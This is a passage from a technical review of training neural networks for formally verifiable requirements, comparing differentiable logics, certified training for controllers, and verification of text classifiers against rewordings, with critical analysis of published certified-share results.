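The weight λ is hard to choose by hand because the logics work on such different scales. In the 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues leave the ordinary loss as it is and multiply the logical loss by

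0.5 · (length of the ordinary loss's gradient) / (length of the logical loss's gradient),

which they recompute during training. If the two lengths are 2 and 0.1, the weight is 10, and the logical loss contributes a gradient of length 1. The requirement then always has half as much pull on the weights as the data, whichever logic supplies the loss.

This makes comparisons between logics fairer. One drawback is that the logical loss's pull on training doesn't fade as the network gets better at meeting the requirement, at least while some gradient remains. Ślusarz and colleagues instead used fixed weights on a two-layer MNIST network and varied their ratio. They also replaced the search for the worst input with random sampling, which is much weaker.

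### One specification for training and proof

If a researcher writes the loss by hand, separately from the verifier's query, the two may not describe the same requirement. Affeldt and colleagues cite work by Casadio and colleagues that found major discrepancies of this kind. Flinkow and colleagues give an example from the same work, in which training limits how far the outputs can move while the verifier checks that the class stays the same, so a network can do well in training and still fail verification.

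Vehicle is a programming language meant to prevent this. The user writes the requirement once, and Vehicle translates it into both a loss function for training and a query for a verifier such as Marabou. If the proof fails, the user retrains with the same specification and tries the proof again, a cycle that researchers call continuous verification.

The query asks for a counterexample, so it contains the opposite of Q. For the ACAS Xu requirement, the verifier looks for an input in the box with

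clear > weak left, and clear > weak right, and clear > strong left, and clear > strong right.

Negating the requirement turns its "or" into an "and", which a verifier can handle as one set of linear inequalities. By contrast, a requirement that "clear of conflict" have the best score is an "and", and its negation is an "or" with four cases to exclude.

A shared specification rules out mismatches in wording, but the loss is still an approximation with all the weaknesses described above.

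### Semantic loss and constraint layers

Other methods use logical knowledge in training but don't search a region of inputs. Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats the network's outputs as the probabilities that independent true-or-false variables are true. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that these variables satisfy the formula.

The 2026 experiments include a task that suits this method, in which a network looks at a photograph of a die and reports which faces are visible. Opposite faces can't both be visible, and in these photographs exactly one of each pair is. If the network gives 0.8 to one face and 0.3 to its opposite, the probability of exactly one is

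0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.62,

and the semantic loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48.

This loss is computed on the outputs for the training images and doesn't penalise violations at slightly altered images, so by itself it gives little reason to expect a proof over an ε-ball to succeed. Property-driven training with a differentiable logic could use the same formula, but would apply it at the worst input an attack found in the ball.

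Constraint layers go further and make violations impossible. Flinkow and colleagues name several designs, including CCN+ and the Semantic Probabilistic Layer, that build the requirement into a part of the network. For ACAS Xu, a simple layer of this type could replace the score of "clear of conflict" by

min(clear, highest of the other four scores).

With this layer, "clear of conflict" cannot be the sole worst-scored advisory, whatever the weights are, so the requirement needs no extra loss and can be proved in one line.

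The layer guarantees only that the formula holds. If the original network scored "clear of conflict" far too high, the layer would lower that score to a tie for last place, and the aircraft would get the same advice as before. Local robustness is harder to build in because a layer receives only the altered image, while the requirement depends on the correct class of the original.

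## Does training for logical requirements raise the certified share?

Training for a logical requirement can greatly raise its certified share, but the gain depends heavily on the loss function. For a rule about pictures of clothes and shoes, a verifier proved 19% of cases after ordinary training, 31% after training with the DL2 logic and 87% after training with QLL. On harder rules, training with most logics brought no gain, because the attacks used in training missed violations that the verifier found within 30 seconds. Training on provable bounds instead of attacks has produced networks that meet their whole specification for collision avoidance and for flight controllers.

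### Four definitions of robustness

Even robustness can be written as several different requirements. In their 2021 study, Casadio and colleagues compare four of them. Each must hold for every input x in the ε-ball around an image x₀:

- Classification robustness: the correct class has the highest score at x.
- Strong classification robustness: the score of the correct class at x is above a fixed threshold η.
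- Standard robustness: the outputs at x and x₀ differ by at most δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: the outputs at x and x₀ differ by at most L times the distance between x and x₀.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness, because x is within ε of x₀ and so the outputs can differ by at most L·ε. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, because the correct class then has a higher probability than all the others combined.

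There is no such order between these two pairs. Suppose a network gives an ambiguous digit a 51% chance of being a 7. A small perturbation that lowers this to 49% may change the class while barely moving the output, and one that raises it to 91% moves the output a lot without changing the class. Casadio and colleagues prefer the standard and Lipschitz versions because a truly ambiguous image should be allowed to change class.

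They trained one network for each of the last three requirements, using DL2 for the loss and PGD to search the ball, with ε = 0.1, η = 0.52, δ = 10 and L = 10. Each network had a single hidden layer of 30 neurons so that the complete verifier Marabou could handle it, and its scores were clipped to between −100 and 100. The table gives the certified share on 200 test images from each of two datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags) and German traffic signs.

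| Dataset and property to prove | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification robustness | Trained for standard robustness | Trained for Lipschitz robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, classification | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Lipschitz | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, classification | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
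| Traffic signs, standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 97.0% |
| Traffic signs, Lipschitz | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Casadio and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to prove a property should train for a stronger one. Their settings suggest why this worked so well for standard robustness. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the target in Lipschitz training was for the outputs to move by at most 1, while the verifier only had to prove that they moved by at most 10. Training directly for standard robustness left no such margin, because the DL2 loss reaches zero once the output movement at the attacked input falls to 10.

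Casadio and colleagues could not prove the Lipschitz property itself for any image, even on the networks trained for it. The property limits the slope arbitrarily close to the image as well as at the edge of the ball, and they judge it to be beyond current solvers such as Marabou. They report only the share proved, so the property may hold for some images where the solver could not decide.

Standard robustness does not depend on which class is right. A network that outputs the same ten scores for every image satisfies it at every image but is useless as a classifier. Dividing all the scores of one of these networks by 100 puts them between −1 and 1, so no score can change by more than 2. The network then also satisfies standard robustness at every image, though its answers and decision boundary are unchanged.

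The Lipschitz-trained networks could still tell the classes apart. Versions with 100 hidden neurons, trained in the same way, had a clean accuracy of 86.6% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 88.2% after ordinary training. Shrinking the scores also can't explain the rise in classification robustness from 1.5% to 34.0%, because it doesn't affect that property. On traffic signs, though, the verifier proved standard robustness for 97% of the images and classification robustness for only 4.5%, so nearly all of the standard robustness proofs are of little use to someone who needs the predicted class to stay the same.

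On Fashion-MNIST, training for strong classification robustness raised the number of images certified for classification robustness only from three to four. One reason may be that the verified networks output clipped scores instead of probabilities, because Marabou could not handle the usual final step that produces probabilities. On a scale up to 100, a score of 0.6 is above the threshold but may not be the highest score.

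Casadio and colleagues did not run Marabou on a network with plain adversarial training, so the table doesn't show that a logical loss does better. When they attacked the larger versions, plain adversarial training gave the best defence against violations of standard and strong classification robustness, with the Lipschitz loss second. They also tested with random sampling, which takes little compute. It found no violations of standard robustness, and violations of strong classification robustness at fewer than 2% of the points.

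### Clothes and shoes

The QLL experiments of 2026 are the largest comparison of logics under one verifier. Flinkow and colleagues trained small convolutional networks five times with each logic, using different random seeds, and gave the Marabou verifier 30 seconds for each case. Their baseline was ordinary training without any attack.

One rule separates clothing from footwear. If a Fashion-MNIST picture shows a piece of clothing, its correct class must score at least as high as sandal, sneaker and ankle boot everywhere in the ε-ball. Likewise, the correct class for a picture of footwear must score at least as high as the clothing classes. The rule still allows the network to mistake a shirt for a coat. The results below are for ε = 0.1, averaged over the five runs. "Own attack" is the share of images for which PGD found no violation using the logic's own loss, and "QLL attack" is the same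 share with the QLL loss. The refuted share is what remains after subtracting the proved and undecided shares.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Own attack | QLL attack | Proved | Undecided | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | – | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 79.2% |
| DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% | 32.4% |
| STL, setting 5 | 87.2% | 99.8% | 56.2% | 25.8% | 35.0% | 39.2% |
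| QLL, p = 5 | 85.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| QLL, p = 1 | 84.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% |

DL2's own attack found no violation of the rule for 99.8% of the images, but the verifier proved the rule for only 31.0% and refuted it for another third. The gap exists partly because the attack missed violations and partly because the verifier could not decide some cases within 30 seconds.

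DL2 training cut the refuted share from 79% to 32%, but the certified share rose by only 12 points because most of the difference became undecided cases. In balls half as wide, where proofs are easier, the verifier certified 85.6% of images with DL2 training and 54.0% with ordinary training.

The certified share is 56 points higher with QLL (p = 5) than with DL2, while the refuted share is about 32 points lower and the undecided share about 25 points lower. If the rule held in every undecided case for DL2, it would hold for 67.6% of images, compared with at least 87.2% for QLL. So at least 19.6 points of the gain come from the rule holding at more inputs. The rest may come from tighter bounds or a shorter search, but the experiment doesn't separate these.

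The 97.4% that the study highlights for this rule in its introduction comes from the full results in the appendix. It uses p = 1, which gives the smoothest "and" of the four settings tried. The main results table uses p = 5, which gives 87.2%, the lowest of the four QLL results. Reporting the best of several settings makes a method look a little better, but it makes no important difference here, because even 87.2% is far above the best STL result of 28.4%.

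Results varied a lot across the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.3 points for QLL (p = 5) and 19.0 for DL2. The reported standard deviation for the baseline is 0.0, which is hard to believe because the same networks varied by 11 points in the smaller balls.

### Opposite faces of a die

The task with photographs of dice has only 68 test images, so each image accounts for about 1.5 percentage points. Flinkow and colleagues tested two versions of the rule about opposite faces, both at a radius of 4/255. "Not both" forbids the network from reporting both faces of an opposite pair, and "exactly one" also requires it to report at least one of them.

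| Training | "Not both", proved | "Exactly one", own attack | "Exactly one", proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.4% | – | 6.2% |
| DL2 | 13.5% | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Gödel | 12.4% | 85.8% | 2.9% |
| Łukasiewicz | 12.4% | 92.2% | 5.9% |
| Product | 12.9% | 92.2% | 3.4% |
| Yager | 11.8% | 91.2% | 3.4% |
| STL, setting 5 | 73.5% | 41.8% | 10.6% |
| QLL, p = 5 | 69.7% | 51.5% | 14.7% |

For the "exactly one" requirement, DL2 and the four fuzzy logics (Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager) did no better than ordinary training. QLL's 14.7% is ten images out of 68, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, so even its lead over the baseline is uncertain.

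For "not both", training with Gödel or Łukasiewicz logic gives the same clean accuracy, proved share and undecided share as ordinary training, to the last decimal and including the standard deviations. The logical loss apparently had no effect on these networks. That would happen if the attack never reached an input where the loss had a gradient.

STL and QLL each brought a large gain on "not both". A network can easily satisfy this rule by reporting too few faces, since it then can't report two opposite ones. Clean accuracy stayed around 83%, so the networks had not stopped reporting faces altogether, but they may have become less likely to report a face in uncertain cases. The "exactly one" rule doesn't allow a network to pass by reporting too few faces, and its certified shares are far lower.

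The dice results don't fully support Flinkow and colleagues' claim that QLL did consistently better than every other logic. STL was slightly ahead on "not both" at the setting shown, and with each logic at its best setting the two were nearly level, at 82.4% for STL and 82.9% for QLL. The QLL attack was also not always reliable. On "exactly one", it found violations in the QLL-trained networks for about half of the images, while the verifier refuted the requirement for 79%.

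### Proofs on 0% of images after attacks that failed on over 90%

The widest gap appeared on ordinary classification robustness, on MNIST with ε = 0.2.

| Training | Own attack | QLL attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Gödel | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Product | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
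| Yager | 93.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| STL, setting 5 | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL, p = 5 | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

For the fuzzy logics, the verifier decided more than 99% of the cases and found a counterexample in every case it decided. The low certified share therefore wasn't caused by the verifier running out of time, which was the usual reason in earlier sections when attack accuracy was high. Loose bounds can't explain it either, because a counterexample is an actual input on which the network fails. The networks were fragile at nearly every image, and the attacks with the fuzzy losses had missed this.

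The likely cause is the vanishing gradient described in the previous section. Training used the same kind of search as these attacks, so it rarely found a violation to learn from, and the networks ended up about as fragile as ordinarily trained ones.

DL2's average of 10.4% is misleading because nearly all of the successes must have come from one of the five networks. Otherwise, the standard deviation could not be as high as 21.6 points, since none of the five values can be negative. QLL's results also varied, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points around an average of 46.0%. On Fashion-MNIST at the same ε, QLL reached 23.2% and all the other logics 0%.

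These gains are measured against ordinary training, not against PGD training on the ordinary loss, which is the obvious alternative for this property. Liu and colleagues' small network, trained with PGD alone, reached a certified share of 86.7% at the same ε. Their network and verifier were different, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, but it gives no reason to choose a logical loss for plain local robustness. The advantage of a logical loss is that it can also express rules such as the one about clothes and shoes.

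The certified shares look much better for the threshold requirement described in the previous section. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.2, the verifier proved it for 99.0% of images after training with either STL or QLL, and for 15.2% after training with DL2. However, a network can raise the correct class above any threshold by adding the same large constant to all ten scores, which doesn't change any of its answers. Flinkow and colleagues therefore treat classification robustness as the stronger requirement, even though the threshold requirement is the one called "strong". Casadio and colleagues had ranked them the other way round because they assumed the scores were probabilities, which add up to 1 and so can't all rise together.

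Affeldt and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it was unclear which logic suits this kind of training best. The QLL experiments, published in May, are good evidence against losses that stay constant once a requirement holds. They are weaker evidence for choosing between STL and QLL, which tied on the threshold requirement and on "not both".

No theory yet predicts the certified share from the loss. Capucci and colleagues want the guarantee to hold in both directions, so that a network that meets its specification also always has a low loss. Flinkow and colleagues concede that they have no bound connecting the QLL loss at the end of training to whether the requirement holds. Such a bound would be valuable because evaluating a loss takes little computing, whereas verification in their experiments took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

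### A drone controller without proofs

The 2025 framework that searches a box for violations is meant as a step towards formal verification, but its experiments contain no proofs. Flinkow and colleagues tested it on a simulated gliding drone shaped like a flying seed. A network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons receives six measurements, such as pitch angle and speed, and shifts the drone's centre of mass to keep the drone on a straight descending path. The network's output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193.

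The researchers trained separate networks for four requirements:

1. Far above the path, the output is at least 0.187, which makes the drone pitch down.
2. Close to the path and at a suitable angle, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. Just above the path, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output is at most 0.187.
4. Close to the path, the output changes by at most 0.3 times the change in the input.

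With ordinary training, an attack found no violation of the first requirement in 34% of cases, and it always found violations of the other three. After DL2 training, it found no violation of the four requirements in 98%, 95%, 95% and 72% of cases, respectively. Random samples always satisfied the requirements after training with a loss based on any of the logics.

On the clothing rule, DL2 scored 99.8% under its own attack but 31.0% under the verifier, so a score measured by attack can be far above the certified share. The drone's network is small and has only six inputs, so a complete verifier might well have determined its certified share.

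A controller that always outputs 0.187, regardless of where the drone is, trivially satisfies all four requirements. Networks trained for the requirements had a typical error of 6% to 18% of the output range, depending on the requirement and the logic, compared with 3% after ordinary training. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the training data break a requirement, but networks would also lose accuracy if their output moved closer to a constant.

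Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that loss-based methods give almost no formal guarantees, and suggest bringing in ideas from certified training.

### Provable bounds over whole regions

Certified training also works for general requirements, because a verifier can bound any output over any box, and training can lower the bound on the worst violation. It is harder over large regions, where the bounds are extremely loose. The precondition for a controller may cover a large part of all possible inputs, whereas an ε-ball around an image is tiny.

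*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), short for abstraction refinement-guided training, splits the input region into boxes during training. An abstraction is a set that provably contains every output the network can produce for a given box of inputs, and refinement means cutting a box into smaller ones so that the set fits more closely. The loss measures how far these sets extend beyond what the requirement allows. Once the loss is zero for every box, the requirement holds for the whole region.

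*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports results for ART on the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. After ordinary training, 9 of the 45 met their safety requirements. After training with ART, all 45 did. Accuracy fell by nearly six points in both groups, to 94.4% for the networks that had been unsafe and 94.3% for those that had already been safe. The loss in the second group is more worrying because the original networks were both safe and highly accurate, so the training method must have caused it.

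The paper proposes a competing method that leaves the network unchanged and corrects unsafe outputs as it runs, much like the constraint layers in the previous section. The correction adds some computing time at every use.

### Controllers that provably settle

Control engineers often want to prove that a system returns to a target state, such as hovering in place for a drone. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the system must settle at the target.

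Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train one network as the controller and another as V. For a box B of states, a threshold ρ and a rate κ, they want to prove that for every state x in B with V(x) < ρ, the next state x′ satisfies

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x), and x′ lies in B.

With κ = 0.1, the energy falls by at least 10% per step. The states with V(x) < ρ form the region of attraction, from which the system is certain to reach the target. The proof needs to cover only one step, because the next state x′ is also in the region and the same statement applies to it. The guarantee assumes that the equations for the system's motion are correct.

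Earlier researchers searched for individual states that broke the condition, trained on them and repeated the search. Like adversarial training, this removes counterexamples without making the bounds tight. The previous best method of this kind needed 8.9 hours to verify one drone controller.

Shi and colleagues' method, CT-BaB, brings branch and bound into the training:

1. Divide B into a grid of smaller boxes.
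2. Compute a provable upper bound on the violation in each box, using linear relaxation, and train both networks to lower it. A second loss term lowers the worst violation that PGD finds.
3. After each pass through the boxes, cut every box that still has a positive bound in two, along the dimension that reduces the loss most.
4. When training ends, run α,β-CROWN, starting from the boxes that training has produced.

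A small example shows why cutting boxes helps. Suppose the state is a single number x, the controller halves it at each step, and V(x) = x². Then V(x′) = 0.25x², which is below the limit of 0.9x² set by κ = 0.1 for every x except 0, where the two are equal. On the box from 0.5 to 1, however, interval bounds show only that V(x′) ≤ 0.25 and 0.9 · V(x) ≥ 0.225, so the proof fails. After a cut at 0.75, these bounds are 0.14 and 0.225 in the lower half and 0.25 and 0.51 in the upper half, so both proofs succeed. CT-BaB cuts only the boxes it has not yet proved, because cutting all of them would waste effort on easy ones.

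The hardest system tested was a drone moving in a vertical plane. In the simpler version, the controller receives the full state, and in the other, it must estimate the state from measurements.

| Version | Verification time, earlier method | Verification time, CT-BaB | Growth of the region of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state known | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| State estimated | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

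These experiments have no certified share, because the verifier has to prove a single statement about one region. The table shows two of the effects that a certified share combines: the condition holds at more states, and the search finishes sooner despite covering a larger region. Part of the time saved comes from reusing the boxes from training, so the networks' tighter bounds don't account for all of it.

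If the factor of 16 refers to volume, the region is only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction, because the full state consists of six numbers (two coordinates, a tilt angle and the rate at which each changes).

This requirement also has a trivial solution. If V is large almost everywhere, hardly any state has V(x) < ρ, and the condition holds because it applies to almost no states. Shi and colleagues therefore add a loss term that rewards a large region of attraction, and report the region's size alongside the verification time.

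## Does training on changes that preserve meaning raise the certified share?

Training on whole regions of reworded inputs usually raises the certified share, while adding reworded examples to the training data can lower it. In one test on medical questions, a verifier certified 62% of the regions for an ordinarily trained network, 38% after the researchers added rewordings to the data, and 82% after PGD training inside the regions. But a high share means little if the regions contain hardly any sentences that people might type, which happens easily with text.

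### The embedding gap

Every point in an ε-ball around a photograph is also an image, but there is no sentence halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a person?". An embedding maps each sentence to a point in space, but most points in that space don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can turn a point back into words. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap in *NLP Verification*.

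A proof over an ε-ball around an embedded sentence is still valid, but the ball may contain no other sentences. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) point out in *ANTONIO*, a paper on their software, that the proof then shows nothing more than a test of that one sentence would. A larger ball contains more sentences, but also far more points that aren't sentences, and the network has to classify all of them correctly.

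### From one sentence to a box

A semantic subspace is a region shaped by actual rewordings. One of the sentences in the "are you a robot?" data is "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?". Casadio and colleagues turn it into a region as follows:

1. Reword it. Simple rules drop a word ("Can u tell if you are a chatbot?"), repeat one, add a "not", use the wrong verb form ("if you is a chatbot"), swap two words or change the tense. This gives six new sentences.
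2. Embed all seven sentences. The language model Sentence-BERT turns each one into 384 numbers.
3. Rotate the embedded data so that the directions in which they vary most line up with the axes, and keep only 30 coordinates.
4. Enclose the seven points in a box. In each coordinate, the box runs from the lowest of the seven values to the highest.

Rotation matters because an upright box fits slanted data badly. The upright box around the four points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1.1, 0.9) has an area of 4. If the points are rotated by 45 degrees, they lie almost along one axis, and the upright box around them has an area of 0.4.

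The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the points, would fit even better, but it takes too long to compute in many dimensions, and the usual verifiers take boxes as input. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and this one was drawn around only seven sentences, so most of the points the verifier has to cover still don't correspond to any sentence. The box is just more likely than a cube to include other rewordings.

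Sentence-BERT is too large for the verifiers, so the proof covers only the small classifier that runs after the embedding and takes the 30 coordinates as input. If a new rewording falls outside every box, the proof doesn't cover it, however close its meaning is to the original sentence.

### Coverage against certified share

Casadio and colleagues used two datasets. The robot dataset has 6,800 questions, half of which, counting ambiguous ones, should make a chatbot disclose that it is not human. The medical dataset has 2,917 questions, including 1,417 medical ones that a chatbot should perhaps decline to answer. The classifier has 128 hidden units and is meant to filter questions before they reach the chatbot. The researchers verified only boxes around the questions that the filter must catch.

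Coverage, called "generalisability" in the paper, is the number of newly generated rewordings that fall inside at least one region. The table gives the results for the robot data. Its certified shares come from running ERAN, an incomplete verifier based on linear relaxation, on an ordinarily trained network.

| Regions | Average volume | New rewordings inside | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
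| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 1.95% | 88.67% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 38.47% | 0.00% |
| Boxes around word-level rewordings | 1.28 · 10⁻³⁰ | 47.67% | 1.80% |
| One box around the whole class | 7.55 · 10⁻¹¹ | 50.91% | 0.00% |

The smallest cubes have a very high certified share (last column), but that figure is misleading on its own. On the medical data their share was even higher, at 97.86%, yet they contained only 10 of 11,209 new rewordings.

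The volumes are tiny because each is a product of 30 widths. A cube with ε = 0.05 is 0.1 wide, so its volume is 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. Together, the word-level boxes fill about 6 parts in 10²³ of the smallest box around the dataset but contain nearly half of the new rewordings, so rewordings evidently cluster in a very small part of the space.

Word-level boxes and cubes with ε = 0.05 have about the same average volume, but the boxes did better in both columns. The difference was larger with the complete verifier Marabou, at 11.69% certified for the boxes and 1.79% for the cubes. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the shape of a region matters as well as its size. That is plausible, but average volume is a poor measure of size here. Doubling every width of a 30-dimensional box multiplies its volume by about a billion, so a few wide boxes can greatly raise the average even if the typical box is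 much smaller than the cube.

The coverage figures for the boxes are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers made the new rewordings from the same original sentences, with many of the same rules they had used to build the boxes. A question worded in an entirely new way may well fall outside the boxes.

### Augmentation, cubes and boxes

Casadio and colleagues then compared three ways of training the same classifier for robustness. Data augmentation adds the reworded sentences to the training set as ordinary examples. PGD on ε-cubes is standard adversarial training, with ε = 0.05. Semantic PGD searches the boxes instead of the ε-cubes.

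For the medical data, the strongest rewordings came from Polyjuice, a language model that generates altered versions of a sentence. The table gives the certified share of the boxes around these rewordings.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified by Marabou | Certified by ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.49% | 61.57% | 50.09% |
| Augmentation with Polyjuice rewordings | 93.19% | 38.22% | 28.59% |
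| PGD on ε-cubes | 95.04% | 66.22% | 59.76% |
| PGD on boxes from character changes | 95.09% | 76.58% | 55.44% |
| PGD on Polyjuice boxes | 93.49% | 82.24% | 57.36% |

Semantic PGD raised Marabou's certified share by 21 points and lowered clean accuracy by one point. It probably raised the share mainly by making the property hold in more boxes. If it had mostly tightened the bounds, ERAN, which depends most on tight bounds, should have gained at least as much as Marabou, but it gained only 7 points. The paper doesn't report how many of the remaining boxes Marabou refuted and how many it left undecided, so the two effects can't be separated exactly.

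Augmentation trains the network at a handful of points in each box and doesn't constrain its output between them. That explains why the certified share might not rise, but not why it fell by 23 points. Overfitting is one possible reason. Accuracy on the training data rose from 96.32% to 98.19% while accuracy on new questions fell, so the boundary may have bent closely around individual sentences and cut through more boxes. Casadio and colleagues didn't test this.

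### Two general claims

The paper concludes from these experiments that augmentation lowers the certified share and that semantic PGD generally beats standard PGD, but its tables only partly support each conclusion.

On the robot data, augmentation sometimes helped. These are the results for boxes around character changes, such as "Are you a ronot?".

| Training | Certified by Marabou | Certified by ERAN |
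|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.88% | 0.87% |
| Augmentation with character changes | 8.49% | 0.00% |
| Augmentation with word changes | 3.87% | 0.00% |
| PGD on ε-cubes | 21.99% | 4.18% |
| PGD on boxes from character changes | 30.41% | 4.43% |

Whether augmentation with character changes raised the certified share depended on the verifier. Marabou certified a larger share for the augmented network than for the ordinary one in all seven kinds of semantic box that the researchers tested on this data, including boxes around word-level changes. ERAN certified a smaller share in all seven. The most likely explanation is that augmentation made the property hold in more boxes but also made ERAN's bounds looser.

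The second claim holds under Marabou, where networks trained with semantic PGD had the highest certified share for every kind of semantic box on both datasets. Under ERAN, though, plain PGD on ε-cubes gave the highest share in all eight comparisons on the medical data. On the robot data, semantic PGD was ahead by at most 1.2 points.

On the Polyjuice boxes, which network ranks higher can depend on the verifier. For the network trained on Polyjuice boxes, ERAN failed to verify at least 25% of the boxes, even though Marabou proved that the property holds there. For the network trained on cubes, the share was at least 6%. Semantic PGD produced the more robust network, but cube training produced one that was easier to prove robust with a looser verifier.

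Even Marabou's 16-point difference between these two networks may be partly due to the size of the boxes. The Polyjuice boxes have about 200 times the average volume of the cubes, which in 30 dimensions corresponds to sides about 19% longer. PGD on slightly larger cubes might have narrowed the difference. For most other kinds of box on the medical data, the difference was only 2 to 4 points.

The choice of verifier mattered as much as the training. On the network trained on Polyjuice boxes, α,β-CROWN certified 88.41% of those boxes, Marabou 82.24% and ERAN 57.36%. One passage in the paper ranks Marabou first, but the table puts α,β-CROWN first. Marabou is complete, meaning it can decide every box given enough time, so it must have left at least 6% of the boxes undecided, even on a network this small.

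Casadio and colleagues also ran CORA, a verifier that can handle zonotopes as well as boxes. A zonotope is built by adding line segments together, so its sides can slant to follow the data. CORA certified 29.10% of the regions when they were boxes and 55.73% when they were zonotopes. Regions that fit the data better can therefore raise the certified share without any change to the network.

### Counting only what was proved

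The coverage figures so far include rewordings in boxes that no verifier had certified. In a second experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only the certified boxes. They mixed character and word changes with rewordings from the chatbot Vicuna, built a box around each sentence and its variants, and ran the verifier Marabou.

| Data and training | Certified share | New rewordings in certified boxes |
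|---|---|---|
| Robot, ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% |
| Robot, semantic PGD | 15.92% | 19.00% |
| Robot, semantic PGD, filtered rewordings | 21.89% | 21.65% |
| Medical, ordinary | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Medical, semantic PGD | 70.61% | 70.05% |
| Medical, semantic PGD, filtered rewordings | 73.47% | 70.60% |

The filter discards rewordings whose embeddings differ too much in direction from the original's. Filtering makes the boxes smaller and so easier to certify, which accounts for part of the rise in the certified share. Even so, the certified boxes together contained slightly more rewordings than before, because more boxes were certified.

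A network could certify 100% of the boxes simply by flagging every question, because all the boxes belong to the class that the filter must catch. Training pushes the network toward this. On the robot test data, semantic PGD raised recall, the share of relevant questions that the network flags, from 91.29% to 98.63%. It also lowered precision, the share of flagged questions that are relevant, from 95.68% to 84.97%.

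The effect was extreme with a larger embedding model based on GPT, where recall reached 99.80% and precision fell to 60.18%. If half of the test questions are relevant, as in the full dataset, that network labels about two-thirds of the irrelevant ones as relevant. Even so, only about 12% of its boxes were certified, because this model's embeddings produced boxes more than 50 orders of magnitude larger in volume.

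Casadio and colleagues accept false alarms because a chatbot that discloses too often that it is a machine does little harm. But a certified share measured on one class should always be reported with the network's precision. For the medical Polyjuice boxes, the clean accuracy of 93.49% at least rules out the trivial solution of assigning every input to that class.

### When a rewording changes the meaning

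The certificate's value depends on whether the rewordings still fit their labels. Two people checked a sample by hand. For rewordings made by rules, they judged that at least 85% kept the right label. For Vicuna's rewordings of the robot data, one judge found the label wrong in 20% of cases and the other in 24%, and they often disagreed about which ones. They didn't check Polyjuice's rewordings.

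Casadio and colleagues propose a measure called embedding error, the share of boxes that contain a sentence from the wrong class. It was at most 0.09%, or 3 boxes in 3,400, and they conclude that the problem isn't severe in practice. But they checked the boxes only for rewordings of questions from the other class. Each box is built to contain the rewordings of its own question, so a reworded robot question that no longer asks about robots is still in the box, and the measure doesn't include it. If a fifth of Vicuna's rewordings are wrong, the errors are independent, and each box has four rewordings, more than half of the unfiltered boxes would contain at least one wrong rewording.

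Labels in the data can cause the reverse problem. The robot data label "are robot you you a" as needing no disclosure, presumably because it is ungrammatical. Word-level changes to "Are you a robot?" produce nearly the same string. A network that fits this label may be unable to satisfy the property in nearby boxes, which could be one reason the certified shares are so much lower for the robot data than for the medical data.

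VNN-COMP now has a text benchmark called safeNLP, which, as Ladner and colleagues describe, uses the same method and the same two datasets.

### Swapping words

A stricter definition of "same meaning" fixes a list of allowed replacements for every word. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allows up to eight similar words in each position and lets an attacker change any number of positions. A typical film review in its data then has about 10³¹ versions, and the longest has 10²⁷¹. No computer can test them all, and augmentation can cover only a tiny fraction.

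Jia and colleagues instead use one box per word that encloses the vectors of all its allowed replacements, so the number of boxes grows only with the length of the text. Training is otherwise much like ordinary IBP training, with added rules for the multiplications and attention layers that language networks use.

The boxes can be loose. Suppose three similar words have the vectors (0.2, 0.9), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.7), and a neuron adds the two coordinates. The sum is 1.1 for every word, but the box allows anything from 0.9 to 1.3. Jia and colleagues therefore insert a trainable layer before they draw the boxes. In the example, the layer could learn to output the sum as one of its coordinates, and the box would have no width along that coordinate.

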